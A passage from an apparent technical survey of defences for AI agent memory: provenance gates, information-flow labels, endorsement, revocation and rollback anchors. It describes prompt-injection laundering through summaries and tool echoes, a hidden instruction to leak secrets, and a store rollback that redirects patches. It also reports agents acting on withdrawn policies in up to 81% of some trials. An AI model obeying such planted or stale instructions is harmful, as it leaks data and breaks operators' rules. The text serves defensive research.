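With no defence, all three attacks succeeded. MemLineage with Coarse weights stopped all three, including the last two, which get past signatures. Each attack gives the same yes-or-no result on every run, so the results show that the code follows its rules but can't be used to estimate a success rate in real use.

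Ouyang and Hou also tried the summary attack on hosted models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

AgentDojo, a public benchmark, hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads during a task. The researchers took six banking pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, and put their gate between GPT-5.3-Codex and its tools. Without the gate, the attack succeeded on one pair and the agent completed two of the six user tasks. With the gate, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed five user tasks when using the version that repairs parameters. For example, if a planted to-do item had supplied the recipient of a transfer, that version replaced it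 with the recipient on the trusted bill.

The agent was then set up to treat workflow records in tool output as trusted instructions. The attack now succeeded on all six pairs, both with no defence and with signatures alone, but it still failed on all six with MemLineage. The agent completed four tasks with parameter repair and two with plain refusal.

AgentDojo has no persistent memory, and the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers. The results are therefore evidence that the gate works when the labels are correct, but they don't test whether the graph would have produced correct labels.

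If the agent writes a derived note without declaring a parent, and hasn't just retrieved anything, the note has no recorded ancestry and is treated as trusted. A strict mode guards against this failure by refusing sensitive actions that rely on such notes, but it also blocks the agent from acting on a reminder the user saved directly, such as one to send an email.

### How TMA-NM fixes authority at the start

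Louck's own design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), uses a monitor outside the model instead of weights. The monitor gives each record its authority when the record is written, according to the channel it came through. A record from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action. An agent's own note may only inform an answer. External content can't justify an action, but an answer may mention it along with its source.

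Whatever the agent derives from several sources gets the lowest trust level among them. The monitor marks a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative tools and every argument and memory that goes into the call is trusted. If a translation tool receives the stranger's comment as an argument, its output is therefore marked untrusted. As described, the rule would not catch a ticket search that uses a trusted query but returns the comment from the ticket database, so the operator would have to keep that tool off the list.

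A value can gain authority only if two independent trusted principals vouch for it or the user freshly authorizes the action. Independent principals have different keys, separate administrators and no shared data source. Louck's example is an internal registry and a bank confirmation. The user's authorization is a single-use token that specifies the tool, the value and the amount, so it can't authorize a second payment or a payment to a different payee.

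At 11:40, the release agent proposes to deploy with one approval because of the research agent's note. The monitor then works through these steps:

1. It identifies the value that the action depends on, namely "one reviewer".
2. It looks for untrusted records that suggested this value and finds the note.
3. It counts the independent trusted principals that back the value. The policy service now says two reviewers, so the count is zero.
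4. It looks for a user authorization for this deployment, finds none and refuses.

### Louck's theorems and tests

Louck modelled the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used its checker to explore every state the model can reach. There are three theorems:

- Any gate that decides from content, or from a lineage link that an attacker can change through content, is open to laundering. The checker found a violation in three moves: write an untrusted record, paraphrase it, act on it.
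- Without origin binding at write time, the safety rule fails.
- With origin binding and the two ways of raising authority, the rule held in all 3,270 reachable states.

The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two principals. Louck also had the checker confirm that no single step from a state satisfying a stated invariant can break the rule. The argument that this holds for any number of slots and sessions was worked out by hand.

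The theorems also follow fairly directly from the model's assumptions. In the model, a paraphrase can change a record's content and lineage link but not its origin, so a gate that reads the origin is guaranteed to be safe, while one that reads the link is not. Louck assumes that channel labels are correct, so the theorems don't show whether real software will give the paraphrase the right origin.

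The experiments compared five classes of defence on eight models, none still current, from six vendors. One class, content scoring, checks whether a record looks trustworthy. Another, single-session flow control, tracks trust within a run but treats stored memory as clean.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded (average of three channels) | Unconfirmed outside value acted on without asking |
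|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Single-session flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the existing defences were no more effective against laundering than having no defence. TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts on each channel, which puts the true attack success rate below about 2%, and every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had corroborated. The result held when Louck ran the monitor on Mem0, a production memory system, where half the attacks succeeded without it. In a separate ablation, removing the route for raising authority still let no attacks succeed, but it cut task success from 96% to 77%.

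One weak point is how the monitor works out which memory supplied a value. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The monitor might also miss an address that a model assembled from several harmless-looking fragments. Corroboration is limited too, since 67% of attacks succeeded when two independent trusted principals were compromised.

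### Did Louck test the real MemLineage?

Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through tool echoes and 61% through false corroboration. The lineage baseline's 47% matches the average of 74, 68 and 0, so the baseline apparently gave no protection against attacks through summaries and echoes and complete protection against false corroboration. This follows from Louck's model, in which laundering removes the link to the untrusted parent and the baseline allows any action for which it finds no such link.

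Ouyang and Hou's tests with missing parents and low weights show that MemLineage can fail like this. But in their main configuration, the software automatically records whatever the agent last retrieved as a parent of the next entry, with weight 1, so an ordinary summary written straight after reading a web page keeps its link to the page. Louck's baseline is better described as MemLineage after an attacker has defeated its attribution, and 47% isn't a fair estimate for the system Ouyang and Hou tested.

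Some of the other comparisons are less accurate. In a study of different attack styles, Louck's lineage baseline let external memory drive an action unless its value conflicted with a registry, even when the memory's origin was correctly recorded. The baseline stopped none of the attacks modelled on Trojan Hippo, in which a planted message stays in memory and later makes the agent send private data to the attacker. MemLineage's gate would block an action based on an external entry whether or not the entry conflicted with a registry. Louck also writes that legitimate outside information can never justify an action in MemLineage, but the gate can ask the user.

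Louck's argument is stronger on tool echoes. In a smaller test on three models, a stricter lineage gate that refused whenever ancestry was unclear stopped every attack through summaries but let through 74% of tool echoes, because the value arrived on a link from a tool that really was trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that audited tools can return attacker-influenced text, but none of their three workloads tests this case separately.

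The designs are closer than the argument suggests, because TMA-NM also needs ancestry. It has to know which sources a note came from before it can give the note the lowest trust level among them. The main difference is that TMA-NM counts every source in full, while MemLineage can discount a source that seems to have had little influence. If MemLineage used Coarse weights and refused whenever ancestry was missing, it would treat summaries much as TMA-NM does. Counting every source in full looks safer for consequential actions, because an attacker could manipulate the discount.

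### FIDES

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) applies the same idea to everything an agent reads during a run. It is part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and the documentation describes it as experimental and available only in Python. It uses information-flow control, the long-established practice of labelling data and restricting where data with each label may go.

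Each piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or user identity). When content combines, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. A tool that can do damage declares which labels it accepts, and the framework checks them before running the tool.

In Microsoft's example, an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub reads one containing a hidden instruction to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The report enters the context labeled untrusted and public. If the model follows the instruction and opens the file, the context becomes private as well as untrusted. The comment tool accepts only public context, so the framework blocks the post or asks the user. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the file-writing tool would have rejected the call because the context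 was untrusted.

By default, FIDES also hides untrusted tool results from the main model and gives it a reference instead. A separate model without tools can read and summarize the text. The summary stays untrusted, which closes the self-summarization channel.

Tool echoes can still get through if a developer mislabels a tool. If a tool has no label of its own, its output takes the combined label of its inputs. A developer can instead give the tool a fixed label, which overrides the labels of its inputs. Microsoft recommends this for tools that fetch data rather than tools that transform it. If a developer labeled a translation tool trusted, its translations of untrusted text would also be labeled trusted.

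Stored notes can also lose their labels. Ouyang and Hou point out that the research design behind FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. Microsoft's version treats unlabelled content as trusted, except for tool results, which it treats as untrusted by default. A note restored without its label could therefore count as trusted or untrusted, depending on how it re-enters the context.

Louck's flow-control baseline, which represents FIDES and a related design, CaMeL, treats all retrieved memory as trusted. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *PerMIT* that the baseline's failures don't apply to every deployment of either system.

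### PerMIT and endorsement

Endorsement means marking an untrusted value as trusted because someone entitled to do so has confirmed it. PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues' memory system, relies on endorsement almost entirely. It marks as trusted only what the user types and the values that the user, or a model standing in for the user, has confirmed. All tool output and summaries of untrusted memory start out untrusted. These defaults address both self-summarization and tool echoes.

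The main model receives untrusted memory only as opaque handles, which are placeholders that reveal nothing about the text they stand for. Suppose the user types a request to email Dr. Lee's number to their sister and includes her address.

1. A separate reader model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory. The main model receives a handle for the result.
2. The main model calls the email tool with the sister's address and the handle. The address passes because the user typed it.
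3. The handle triggers a confirmation gate, which shows the exact text that would be sent, its source and the user's original request.
4. If the text is a planted instruction, the user rejects it and nothing is sent. If it is the phone number, the user accepts, and PerMIT saves a confirmed copy for use with the email tool. The original stays untrusted.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design and check the single-user core in Lean 4, a proof assistant, for runs of any length. First, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is a value the user typed or approved for that tool. Second, if two runs have the same typed input, timing, random choices, and gate displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, whatever the hidden memory contains. Neither property helps if the user approves something harmful.

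An approval in PerMIT covers an exact value and a tool, but it isn't tied to a task, a time or the other arguments in the call. If a user approved "one reviewer" for the deployment tool at 11:20, the approval would still be in force after 11:30, even though the rule had changed by then. Louck's single-use token avoids this but requires more prompts.

On the Trojan Hippo benchmark, no attack succeeded against PerMIT on any of the four main models when a language model made the decisions at the gate. However, attacks succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time even when the gate accepted everything, so the result is weak evidence of how good those decisions were. The language model gatekeepers also rejected 8% to 32% of the benign requests they saw.

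### Handoffs and shared memory

Tracking origin is harder when one agent hands off to another, because the receiver usually can't see what the sender had in its context. Louck puts memory shared between agents outside TMA-NM's scope. MemLineage treats a message from another agent as external unless the receiver trusts the machine that agent runs on, and its log is designed for a single host. A summary from a partner company's agent therefore couldn't be used to justify a sensitive action, even if that agent had tracked its sources carefully.

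PerMIT lets many users share memory. An entry can be used without personal confirmation once enough distinct identities (ten in the experiments) have endorsed its exact text for the same tool. Each identity has one vote, so planting a claim repeatedly under one identity gains nothing. If a reviewer rejects the entry, promotion stops and the next 31 eligible users who encounter it form a panel. Twenty of them must accept the entry to clear it.

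Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry would be promoted in at most 0.9% of attempts, assuming that each honest reviewer catches poison 60% of the time and the attacker controls two identities. More than 90% of that risk comes from the panel, so requiring more endorsements would barely reduce it. In a live test, none of the 12 planted entries was promoted. The calculation treats reviewers' mistakes as independent, and simulations showed a higher risk when they were correlated. Correlated mistakes could matter in practice because each live community used a single family of models for reviewing.

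### The cost of cautious labels

If labels can only become less trusted, more and more of an agent's memory becomes untrusted over time. Microsoft acknowledges that once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Notes saved during that run are also untrusted, and so is any later session that retrieves one of them.

This can happen quickly. Suppose each session retrieves eight notes at random and one note in ten is untrusted. Only about 43% of sessions (0.9⁸) would have a clean context. If three notes in ten are untrusted, the figure drops to about 6%. Every tainted session then adds more untrusted notes.

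In rough terms, the strictest defence in the Trojan Hippo benchmark marks a whole session as untrusted after any outside read, then blocks outgoing tools. With GPT-5.4 and a retrieval memory, Jiang and colleagues found that this defence reduced the average score on seven useful abilities from 99% to 67%. In every configuration they tested, it left the agent unable to perform at least one of the seven.

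Marking the session untrusted didn't block every leak. With GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded under each of two memory types. The email search tool had set the mark in one component, but the sending tool checked a different one, which never got the update.

Checking each parameter separately blocks fewer legitimate actions than labelling the whole context. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. Labelling the whole context blocked all 13. Checking which source supplied each parameter allowed nine of them and still stopped all 13 of the attacker's values.

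Notes that can't justify an action may still help with answers, and all of these designs allow this in some form. This is also risky, since a person may act on a wrong answer. Louck reports that poisoned memory still biased answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

The extra work cautious labelling creates depends largely on whether a better source exists. The release agent can ignore the research agent's note and read the signed deploy rule. But a supplier's new bank details may exist only in an email, in which case somebody has to check them. Louck hasn't measured how often two independent sources are available for routine actions, and Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how long people spend reviewing requests. Without those figures, it is hard to say how many prompts a user would face, or how soon they might start approving them without reading them.

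## Checking whether a single record is still current

A record's signature and ancestry are evidence of how it was written. They don't change when the policy service withdraws version 7 of the deploy rule at 11:30, so the release agent must separately check the record's age, whether it is the latest version, and whether the issuer has withdrawn it.

A record's age doesn't show whether it is the latest version or still in force, and the latest version isn't always the one in force. An expenses policy from 2019 may still be in force. If a company cancels a rule without replacing it, even the latest version is no longer in force. If a supplier honours last year's price list for existing customers after publishing a new one, the older list is still in force for them. At 11:40, version 7 is only twenty minutes old, but it is neither the latest version nor in force.

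| Method | What the receiver must know | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp with expiry | The issue time, the lifetime and how wrong its clock may be | The issuer withdraws the record before it expires |
| Version number | The latest number for that subject | The receiver missed the latest version |
| Conditional request | Where the source is, and the version label of its own copy | The source is unreachable, or another cache answers in its place |
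| Nonce challenge | How to reach the issuer, and which nonce it sent | The issuer signs an old value or doesn't reply |
| Lease | How long the issuer has promised to leave the record unchanged | The receiver's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast |
| Revocation list | The record's ID and the current list | The receiver has an old list or none |

### Expiry and clock error

If the policy service gives each rule a lifetime of 60 minutes, version 7, re-issued at 11:20, expires at 12:20. The simplest test is for the release agent to accept the rule until its own clock reaches 12:20. If that clock is two minutes slow, the agent can accept version 7 until 12:22, 52 minutes after its replacement. In the worst case, the service withdraws a rule immediately after issuing it, and the agent can still accept it for 62 minutes.

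A stricter test allows for the clock error:

```
accept if  receiver's clock + maximum clock error < issue time + lifetime
```

If the maximum clock error is two minutes, the agent never accepts version 7 after 12:20. However, an agent with an accurate clock stops accepting it at 12:18, and one whose clock is two minutes fast stops at 12:16. The issuer's clock may be wrong too, so the maximum error has to cover the difference between the two clocks.

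*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, describes how devices prove what software they run. It takes the opposite approach, enlarging the acceptance threshold to cover the clock error, so a receiver doesn't reject good evidence but may accept some that has expired. The stricter test is safer for a production release.

Copying can also reset a record's age. If the release agent measures the record's age from when it reads the replica at 11:40, it will accept version 7 until 12:40, and another agent that copies the rule from it could add another hour. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, RFC 9111), the standard for reusing stored web responses, avoids this by having each cache report the response's total age, including time spent in earlier caches. A pipeline can do the same by keeping the issuer's original timestamp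 on every copy.

Derived records need the same care. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a rule that a permission one agent delegates to another can't outlast the original. By the same logic, a summary of version 7 written at 11:40 should expire at 12:20, when version 7 does.

### Finding the latest version

The release agent can't use a version number to check whether the record is current, because it has never seen version 8. Even an agent that had seen version 8 could lose its record of having seen it if someone restored the agent's whole store from an old backup.

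Version numbers also depend on recognising two records as versions of the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested agent memory on 892 facts that changed over time. Similarity search can't identify the current version when the question names only the subject, because every version matches. Memory systems that group records by subject did much worse when the statements didn't name the subject consistently. A store that files version 7 under "deploy rule" and version 8 under "release approvals" may keep both as current.

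Returning the current version of a record first isn't enough if older versions follow it. Murshed compared two memory policies that returned the same top result for every test query. When the records had no dates, one model reading the results was 29.5 percentage points more accurate under one policy than the other, and a second model was 65.6 points more accurate.

The release agent can avoid searching altogether by asking the source whether its copy is still the latest. In HTTP, this takes four steps:

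1. The policy service sends version 7 with a short version label, called an entity tag or ETag.
2. The agent stores the rule and the label together.
3. At 11:40, the agent asks for the rule again and includes the label in its request.
4. If the rule hasn't changed, the service replies "304 Not Modified" without sending it again. Otherwise, it sends version 8.

A cache between the agent and the policy service may reply "not modified" itself if its copy of version 7 hasn't expired. The agent can ask caches to check with the policy service first, but caches can ignore that request. They must follow instructions from the policy service, so it should mark its rules "no-cache", which requires a check before each reuse.

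Hyperwise's *FreshCtx*, an open-source Python library, applies similar checks to files, databases and agent tools. The developer declares which sources a decision depends on, and before a protected action, the library compares their current fingerprints or versions with the recorded ones. If it can't reach a source, it marks the source unverifiable and blocks the action by default. Hyperwise notes that a "current" result doesn't prove that the source is true or that the action is authorized.

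### Challenging the issuer with a nonce

The agent can also send a nonce, which the policy service signs together with the rule, so that a replica can't answer with an old reply. Neither side needs an accurate clock, but each check takes an extra round trip, and the agent has to store each nonce until the reply arrives.

A correct nonce shows only that the signature is recent. If the service's signing server fetched version 7 of the rule at 11:25, it could sign that copy with a fresh nonce at 11:40. Under the IETF guide, the signer is responsible for checking that old values are still valid before signing them. If the receiver trusts the signer to report how long the signer has held a value, the receiver can add that period to the time since it sent the nonce. Here the total would be about 15 minutes, within a 60-minute limit.

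### Leases and notices of withdrawal

An expiry date is only a prediction, since the issuer can still change the record before then. With a lease, which Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* for copies of shared files, the server that holds the original commits not to change it during the lease's term unless the leaseholder approves. A leaseholder that approves a change discards its copy. If the leaseholder doesn't respond, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

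With leases, the policy service would have to wait for every unreachable agent's lease to expire before version 8 could take effect. One crashed agent with a 60-minute lease could keep a dangerous rule in force for an hour, so leases on rules like this should be short. Short leases require clocks that agree closely, though. Gray and Cheriton subtract the clock error and the message delay from the term, so a two-minute error would use up a 10-second lease. If the server states the term as a duration instead of an end time, the clocks only have to run at nearly the same speed.

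If the agent's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the agent may use a lease after it has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause extra requests.

With a revocation list, the receiver accepts a record unless its ID is on the list. An old list looks much like a current list with nothing new on it, so an attacker who can withhold updates can make the receiver keep accepting version 7 after it has been withdrawn. The list therefore needs its own signature and expiry time. If each list expires after five minutes and the agent refuses to act without a current one, the agent can use a withdrawn rule for at most seven minutes, including the clock error. Web certificate systems have long used such lists, along with services that report the status of a single certificate.

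The issuer could also notify each receiver directly. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) finds that most of the damage occurs between sending a revocation notice and receiving the acknowledgement, a period it argues formal analyses miss because they often treat revocation as instant. Gray and Cheriton describe an older example, the Andrew file system. When its server couldn't reach a client, it let changes go ahead, and the client could keep using stale data for up to ten minutes. Notices speed up withdrawal, but the receiver still needs an expiry date in case a notice gets lost.

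### Choosing a lifetime

The lifetime should depend mainly on how much harm a stale record could do before it expires. *VERA* (2026), on revoking authority that one agent has passed to another, gives a simple estimate:

stale actions = rate of action × (lifetime + delay)

In the deploy example, the delay is the two-minute clock error. If the company ships six releases an hour, a 60-minute lifetime allows about six releases under a withdrawn rule. To limit that to about one, the lifetime can be at most 8 minutes, which is the 10 minutes between releases minus the clock error.

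Shorter lifetimes mean more requests. In Gray and Cheriton's model, one request covers the read that triggers it and the reads expected before the copy expires. The table applies this model, with the simple expiry test, to 200 agents that each read the rule about once a minute.

| Lifetime | Longest use after withdrawal | Releases in that time | Requests per hour | Longest outage covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
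| 60 minutes | 62 minutes | About 6 | About 200 | 60 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 10 minutes | About 1 | About 1,330 | 8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | Fewer than 1 | 6,000 | 1 minute |
| None (ask every time) | Travel time of one reply | Almost none | 12,000 | None |

Even the short 8-minute lifetime needs only 11% as many requests as checking every time. Gray and Cheriton found a similar reduction for file access in 1989, when a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10%.

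The drawback in the last column is more serious, because if the policy service goes down, releases stop as soon as the agents' copies expire. HTTP normally lets a disconnected cache serve an expired response, but if the source has marked the response "must-revalidate", the cache has to return an error. Fielding and colleagues reserve that mark for cases where skipping the check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to happen. A production release seems to be such a case. An agent that is only explaining the deploy process could use the expired rule and mention its date.

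Averages can mislead when agents act in bursts. A malfunctioning agent could ship six releases in the first minute after a withdrawal, before an 8-minute lifetime runs out. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* proposes limiting the number of actions between checks instead of the time, which caps the damage however fast the agent acts. For example, the release agent could have to check again after every release.

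How quickly a record goes out of date also matters. *ToolCaching* (2026), on reusing the results of agents' tool calls, notes that an encyclopedia entry may stay valid for weeks while a sensor reading may expire in seconds. When a web response has no expiry date, caches may estimate its lifetime, typically as 10% of the time since it last changed. That method would give a deploy rule unchanged for 200 days a lifetime of 20 days, no matter how much harm an outdated rule could do.

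### What five memory systems do with a withdrawn policy

Many agent memory systems use soft revocation, which means marking a contradicted fact as invalid but keeping it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark affects what an agent does. They examined Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

Each test had three steps:

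1. The researchers put a withdrawn policy and its replacement into the store. In the direct runs, they wrote records in the system's own format, with an expiry mark where the format allowed one. In the indirect runs, they supplied plain text about the change and left the system to work out that the old policy no longer applied.
2. They asked an ordinary question about the subject, and the system returned the records most similar to it.
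3. An agent received the text of those records, without dates or status marks, and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the old policy allowed.

One of the nine scenarios is nearly the same as the deploy example, with an old policy that requires only one reviewer. Others involve sending personal data to outside vendors and deleting backups. Eight use a superseded policy, and the ninth uses a stored instruction to grant access. In five of the nine, the system prompt also forbade the unsafe action. The researchers tested nine models from six vendors, with ten trials for each pair of scenario and model, under six conditions.

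In the direct runs, Graphiti returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above the replacement. So did mem0 once the researchers turned off its filter for expired records. The paper reports this as 81 of 81 pairs of scenario and model, but the model does not affect the search, so there were only nine different queries. Shen and colleagues attribute the ranking to the more absolute wording of the old policies. They wrote the policies themselves, and real ones might rank differently.

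Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials on Graphiti and 42.1% on mem0 without its filter. The table combines the two systems, with 1,620 trials per condition.

| Condition | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| No defence | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter comparing the chosen action with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter excluding records marked as revoked | 0% |
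| Store-level filter and prompt together | 0% |
| Guard designed by the researchers | 0% |

The prompt did little because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was out of date. The output filter's result probably overstates how well it works, since the researchers gave it the text of the withdrawn policies. The store-level filter worked by keeping the old policy away from the agent. Such a filter can be quick. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports about 2.1 seconds for a search that drops superseded facts by a fixed rule, compared with 16 to 18 seconds when a language model re-ranks or verifies the results.

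The rate of unsafe actions varied greatly between scenarios. In the deploy scenario, agents approved the release in 77.8% of trials. Across the four scenarios whose prompts had no rule against the unsafe action, the rate was 81.0%. In the scenarios with a rule, it was 12.9%, or 4.6% excluding the backup scenario, which accounted for most of the cases. The two groups differ in other ways, and no scenario was run both with and without the rule, so the gap doesn't measure how much a rule helps.

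The rate ranged across models from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Vendors have since released newer models, but even a better model can't use a mark that is missing from its input. It might notice the conflict and ask somebody, but this test couldn't show that because the agents had to pick from fixed actions.

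### Does any of them enforce revocation by default?

In tests by Shen and colleagues, mem0 with its default settings withheld every record directly marked as expired, and agents took no unsafe action in 810 trials. Turning off the filter that did this made 39 of the 81 pairs of scenario and model less safe and none safer. The mem0 results contradict the claim in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default.

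| System | Old policy in direct runs | Old policy in indirect runs |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned despite its mark | Marked in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | Not tested, because its interface can't store a fact as already revoked | Marked in 6 of 9, but the mark is hidden from applications |
| mem0, default | Withheld | Never marked |
| mem0, filter off | Returned despite its mark | Never marked |
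| langmem | Deleted | Never marked |
| cognee | Deleted | Never marked |

The indirect runs explain the claim. mem0 enforces an expiry mark if a record has one, but it doesn't add one when the change appears in ordinary text, so it stores both policies as current. The paper's main text has a more accurate version of the claim, that no system enforces revocation in every case.

Revocation can therefore fail in three ways. The system may never record the revocation, as with mem0, langmem and cognee in the indirect runs. It may record the revocation but hide the mark from the application, as Zep does. Or it may expose the mark but ignore it when searching, as Graphiti does by default. An operator can fix Graphiti's problem with a filter, but a filter won't work if the mark is missing or hidden.

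A missing mark did less harm in these tests than one might expect, possibly because the stored text itself made the change clear. In the indirect runs without a defence, agents took the unsafe action in only 5% of trials on cognee and 10% on Graphiti, compared with 45% on Zep. But people don't always state a change so explicitly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it outright. For example, an agent remembers that someone takes the train to work every day, and that person later mentions that they have retired. The best model scored 55.2% overall.

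### Why provenance checks pass a withdrawn policy

Every old policy in these tests would have passed both signature and ancestry checks, because it was the organization's own, unaltered, and had no untrusted sources. Shen and colleagues note that this is true by construction, and name SMSR's signatures and Louck's TMA-NM as examples of such checks.

Provenance evidence dates from when the writer created the record, so it can't show whether the record was later withdrawn. An expiry date is the closest substitute, because the writer can set it in advance. Anything more precise has to reach the receiver later, as a revocation list, a newer version or a reply from the source.

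### The guard and its limits

Shen and colleagues' guard is software that sits between the agent and any memory system and uses two stages to check the records each search returns.

1. It withholds any record that the memory system has marked as revoked.
2. It compares the remaining records in pairs and looks for conflicts. Two records conflict if the shorter one shares at least 45% of its significant words with the other and there is also a sign of disagreement, such as opposite terms, different numbers or a "not" in only one of them. The guard then withholds the older record.

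If the guard can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the higher-ranked record as newer. On one memory system without dates, that version withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

Where marks exist, the guard's perfect score isn't independent evidence, because its first stage reads the same marks as the store-level filter. The indirect runs are a better test. On mem0, where the store-level filter had no marks to use, the guard reduced unsafe actions from 5 in 810 trials to zero in the default configuration, and from 24 to zero in the other. On Zep, which often splits one policy into several records, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315. On cognee and Graphiti, unsafe actions rose slightly, though perhaps only by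 chance.

The second stage also withheld 22 of 132 current facts across all the indirect runs. One reason may be that it mistakes rules with different scopes for conflicting rules. In the deploy example, "Test deploys need 1 reviewer" and "Production deploys need 2 reviewers" share most of their words but have different numbers, so they meet the definition of a conflict. If the test rule is newer, the guard withholds the production rule, even though both are in force. Comparing each record's scope would prevent this mistake, but the guard reads only text, dates and revocation marks.

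### When an agent records its decision

The store-level filter reduced unsafe actions to zero in tests where the agent never wrote to memory. Shen and colleagues also tested an agent that acted on a withdrawn policy and saved its decision. The filter still removed the old policy, but the saved decision was not marked as withdrawn.

These tests used Graphiti. When the researchers stored the decision as an explicit record, the second agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter, and the rate was 83.1% by the fourth agent. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal text ingestion, most of it never reached the store, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. These figures cover only runs in which the first agent had already chosen the unsafe action, so they don't measure how often the whole sequence would occur.

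Asking another agent to review the decision didn't help much. The reviewer searched the same store with its own question, without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent made an unsafe decision, the reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of runs. Even when the first agent saved nothing, the rate was 81.7%, because the reviewer's search also returned the old policy. Filtering every agent's search reduced unsafe decisions to zero, but filtering only the first agent's would have left the reviewer exposed to the old policy.

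If the saved decision's ancestry record lists version 7 as a parent, the host can find the decision when the policy service withdraws version 7 and stop the decision from justifying further releases. An expiry date inherited from version 7 would also stop this, but later. The host shouldn't delete the decision, because the agent did approve a release with one reviewer.

### Keeping withdrawn records for audit

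The withdrawn policy is worth keeping for a similar reason. Version 7 was in force at 11:25, so a release then needed only one approval. A release at 11:40 with one approval would have broken the rules, and an investigator would want to know which version the agent had read. Deleting version 7, as langmem and cognee did in the direct runs, keeps agents from acting on it but makes both releases harder to investigate.

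In its evaluation, *PACMI* (2026), a method for invalidating outdated agent memories, counts an answer as an error if it presents an outdated memory as current, but not if it uses the memory as evidence about the past. A store can support both current and historical uses by offering two kinds of search. Ordinary search leaves out withdrawn records. Historical search returns them with their dates of validity, but they can't be used to justify an action.

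## Detecting a store that has been rolled back

Suppose the release agent's store did receive version 8 of the deploy rule at 11:30, and at 11:35 somebody restores the whole store from a backup made at 11:25. The restore may be an attack or an administrator's repair of a damaged disk. Either way, at 11:40 the agent finds version 7 with a valid signature, and its highest recorded version number for the rule is 7 again. The log ends before version 8, and its root matches its entries.

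No check that reads only the store can detect a rollback. The restored contents are identical to those that passed at 11:25, so they pass again. Encryption doesn't help, since the backup decrypts with the same key. Expiry dates partly help, because they are checked against a clock outside the store. Version 7 still expires at 12:20, and a revocation list issued at 11:25 and valid for five minutes would have expired by 11:30. But an agent's notes, instruction files and conversation history usually have no expiry date.

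To detect a rollback, the receiver needs at least one input that was not rolled back with the store. This input, called an anchor, is a reference to the latest valid state, kept where someone who can alter the store cannot also alter the anchor. It can be as small as a single number or hash.

### A revoked review service

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives an agent such an anchor. In one of its cases, an organization's agent sends code patches out for security review, and the instruction file AGENTS.md names the service to use. Version 1 approves Reviewer-A, an outside vendor. Version 2 withdraws that approval for confidential data and sends embargoed patches (security fixes not yet public) only to Reviewer-B, an internal service. Both services offer the same tool with the same description, so the agent can tell which to use only from the file.

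The attacker stops the agent, restores the local state from the time of version 1, and lets the agent resume. A user then asks it to submit an embargoed patch to the currently authorized service. If the agent follows version 1, it sends the patch to the outside vendor. A content filter would not flag the file, because it contains instructions that the organization wrote and once intended.

### What ElephantAgent covers

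ElephantAgent adds two components to an agent. The Context Guard controls what reaches the model. The State Continuity Module is a ledger on other machines that stores a numbered list of digests, one for each state the agent has been in.

The digest is a hash of a canonical encoding of the agent's tool state and memory. Tool state means each tool's name, description, input and output formats, and permissions. Memory consists of long-term instructions such as AGENTS.md, files that the operator has enrolled for protection, and the transcript of queries, tool results and responses. The digest excludes ordinary workspace files, such as build outputs and logs, because other programs constantly rewrite them.

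The user approves the initial tools and memory before the agent's first query. The guard then commits their digest as entry 0 and saves a sealed snapshot, a copy encrypted and authenticated with a key that only the guard holds.

### One query, step by step

Suppose entry 17 in the ledger is the digest of a state containing version 1 of AGENTS.md, and entry 18 the digest of the next state, containing version 2. When a query arrives, ElephantAgent goes through these steps:

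1. The guard reads the current tools and memory and computes their digest.
2. It sends the ledger a new nonce and asks for the latest entry.
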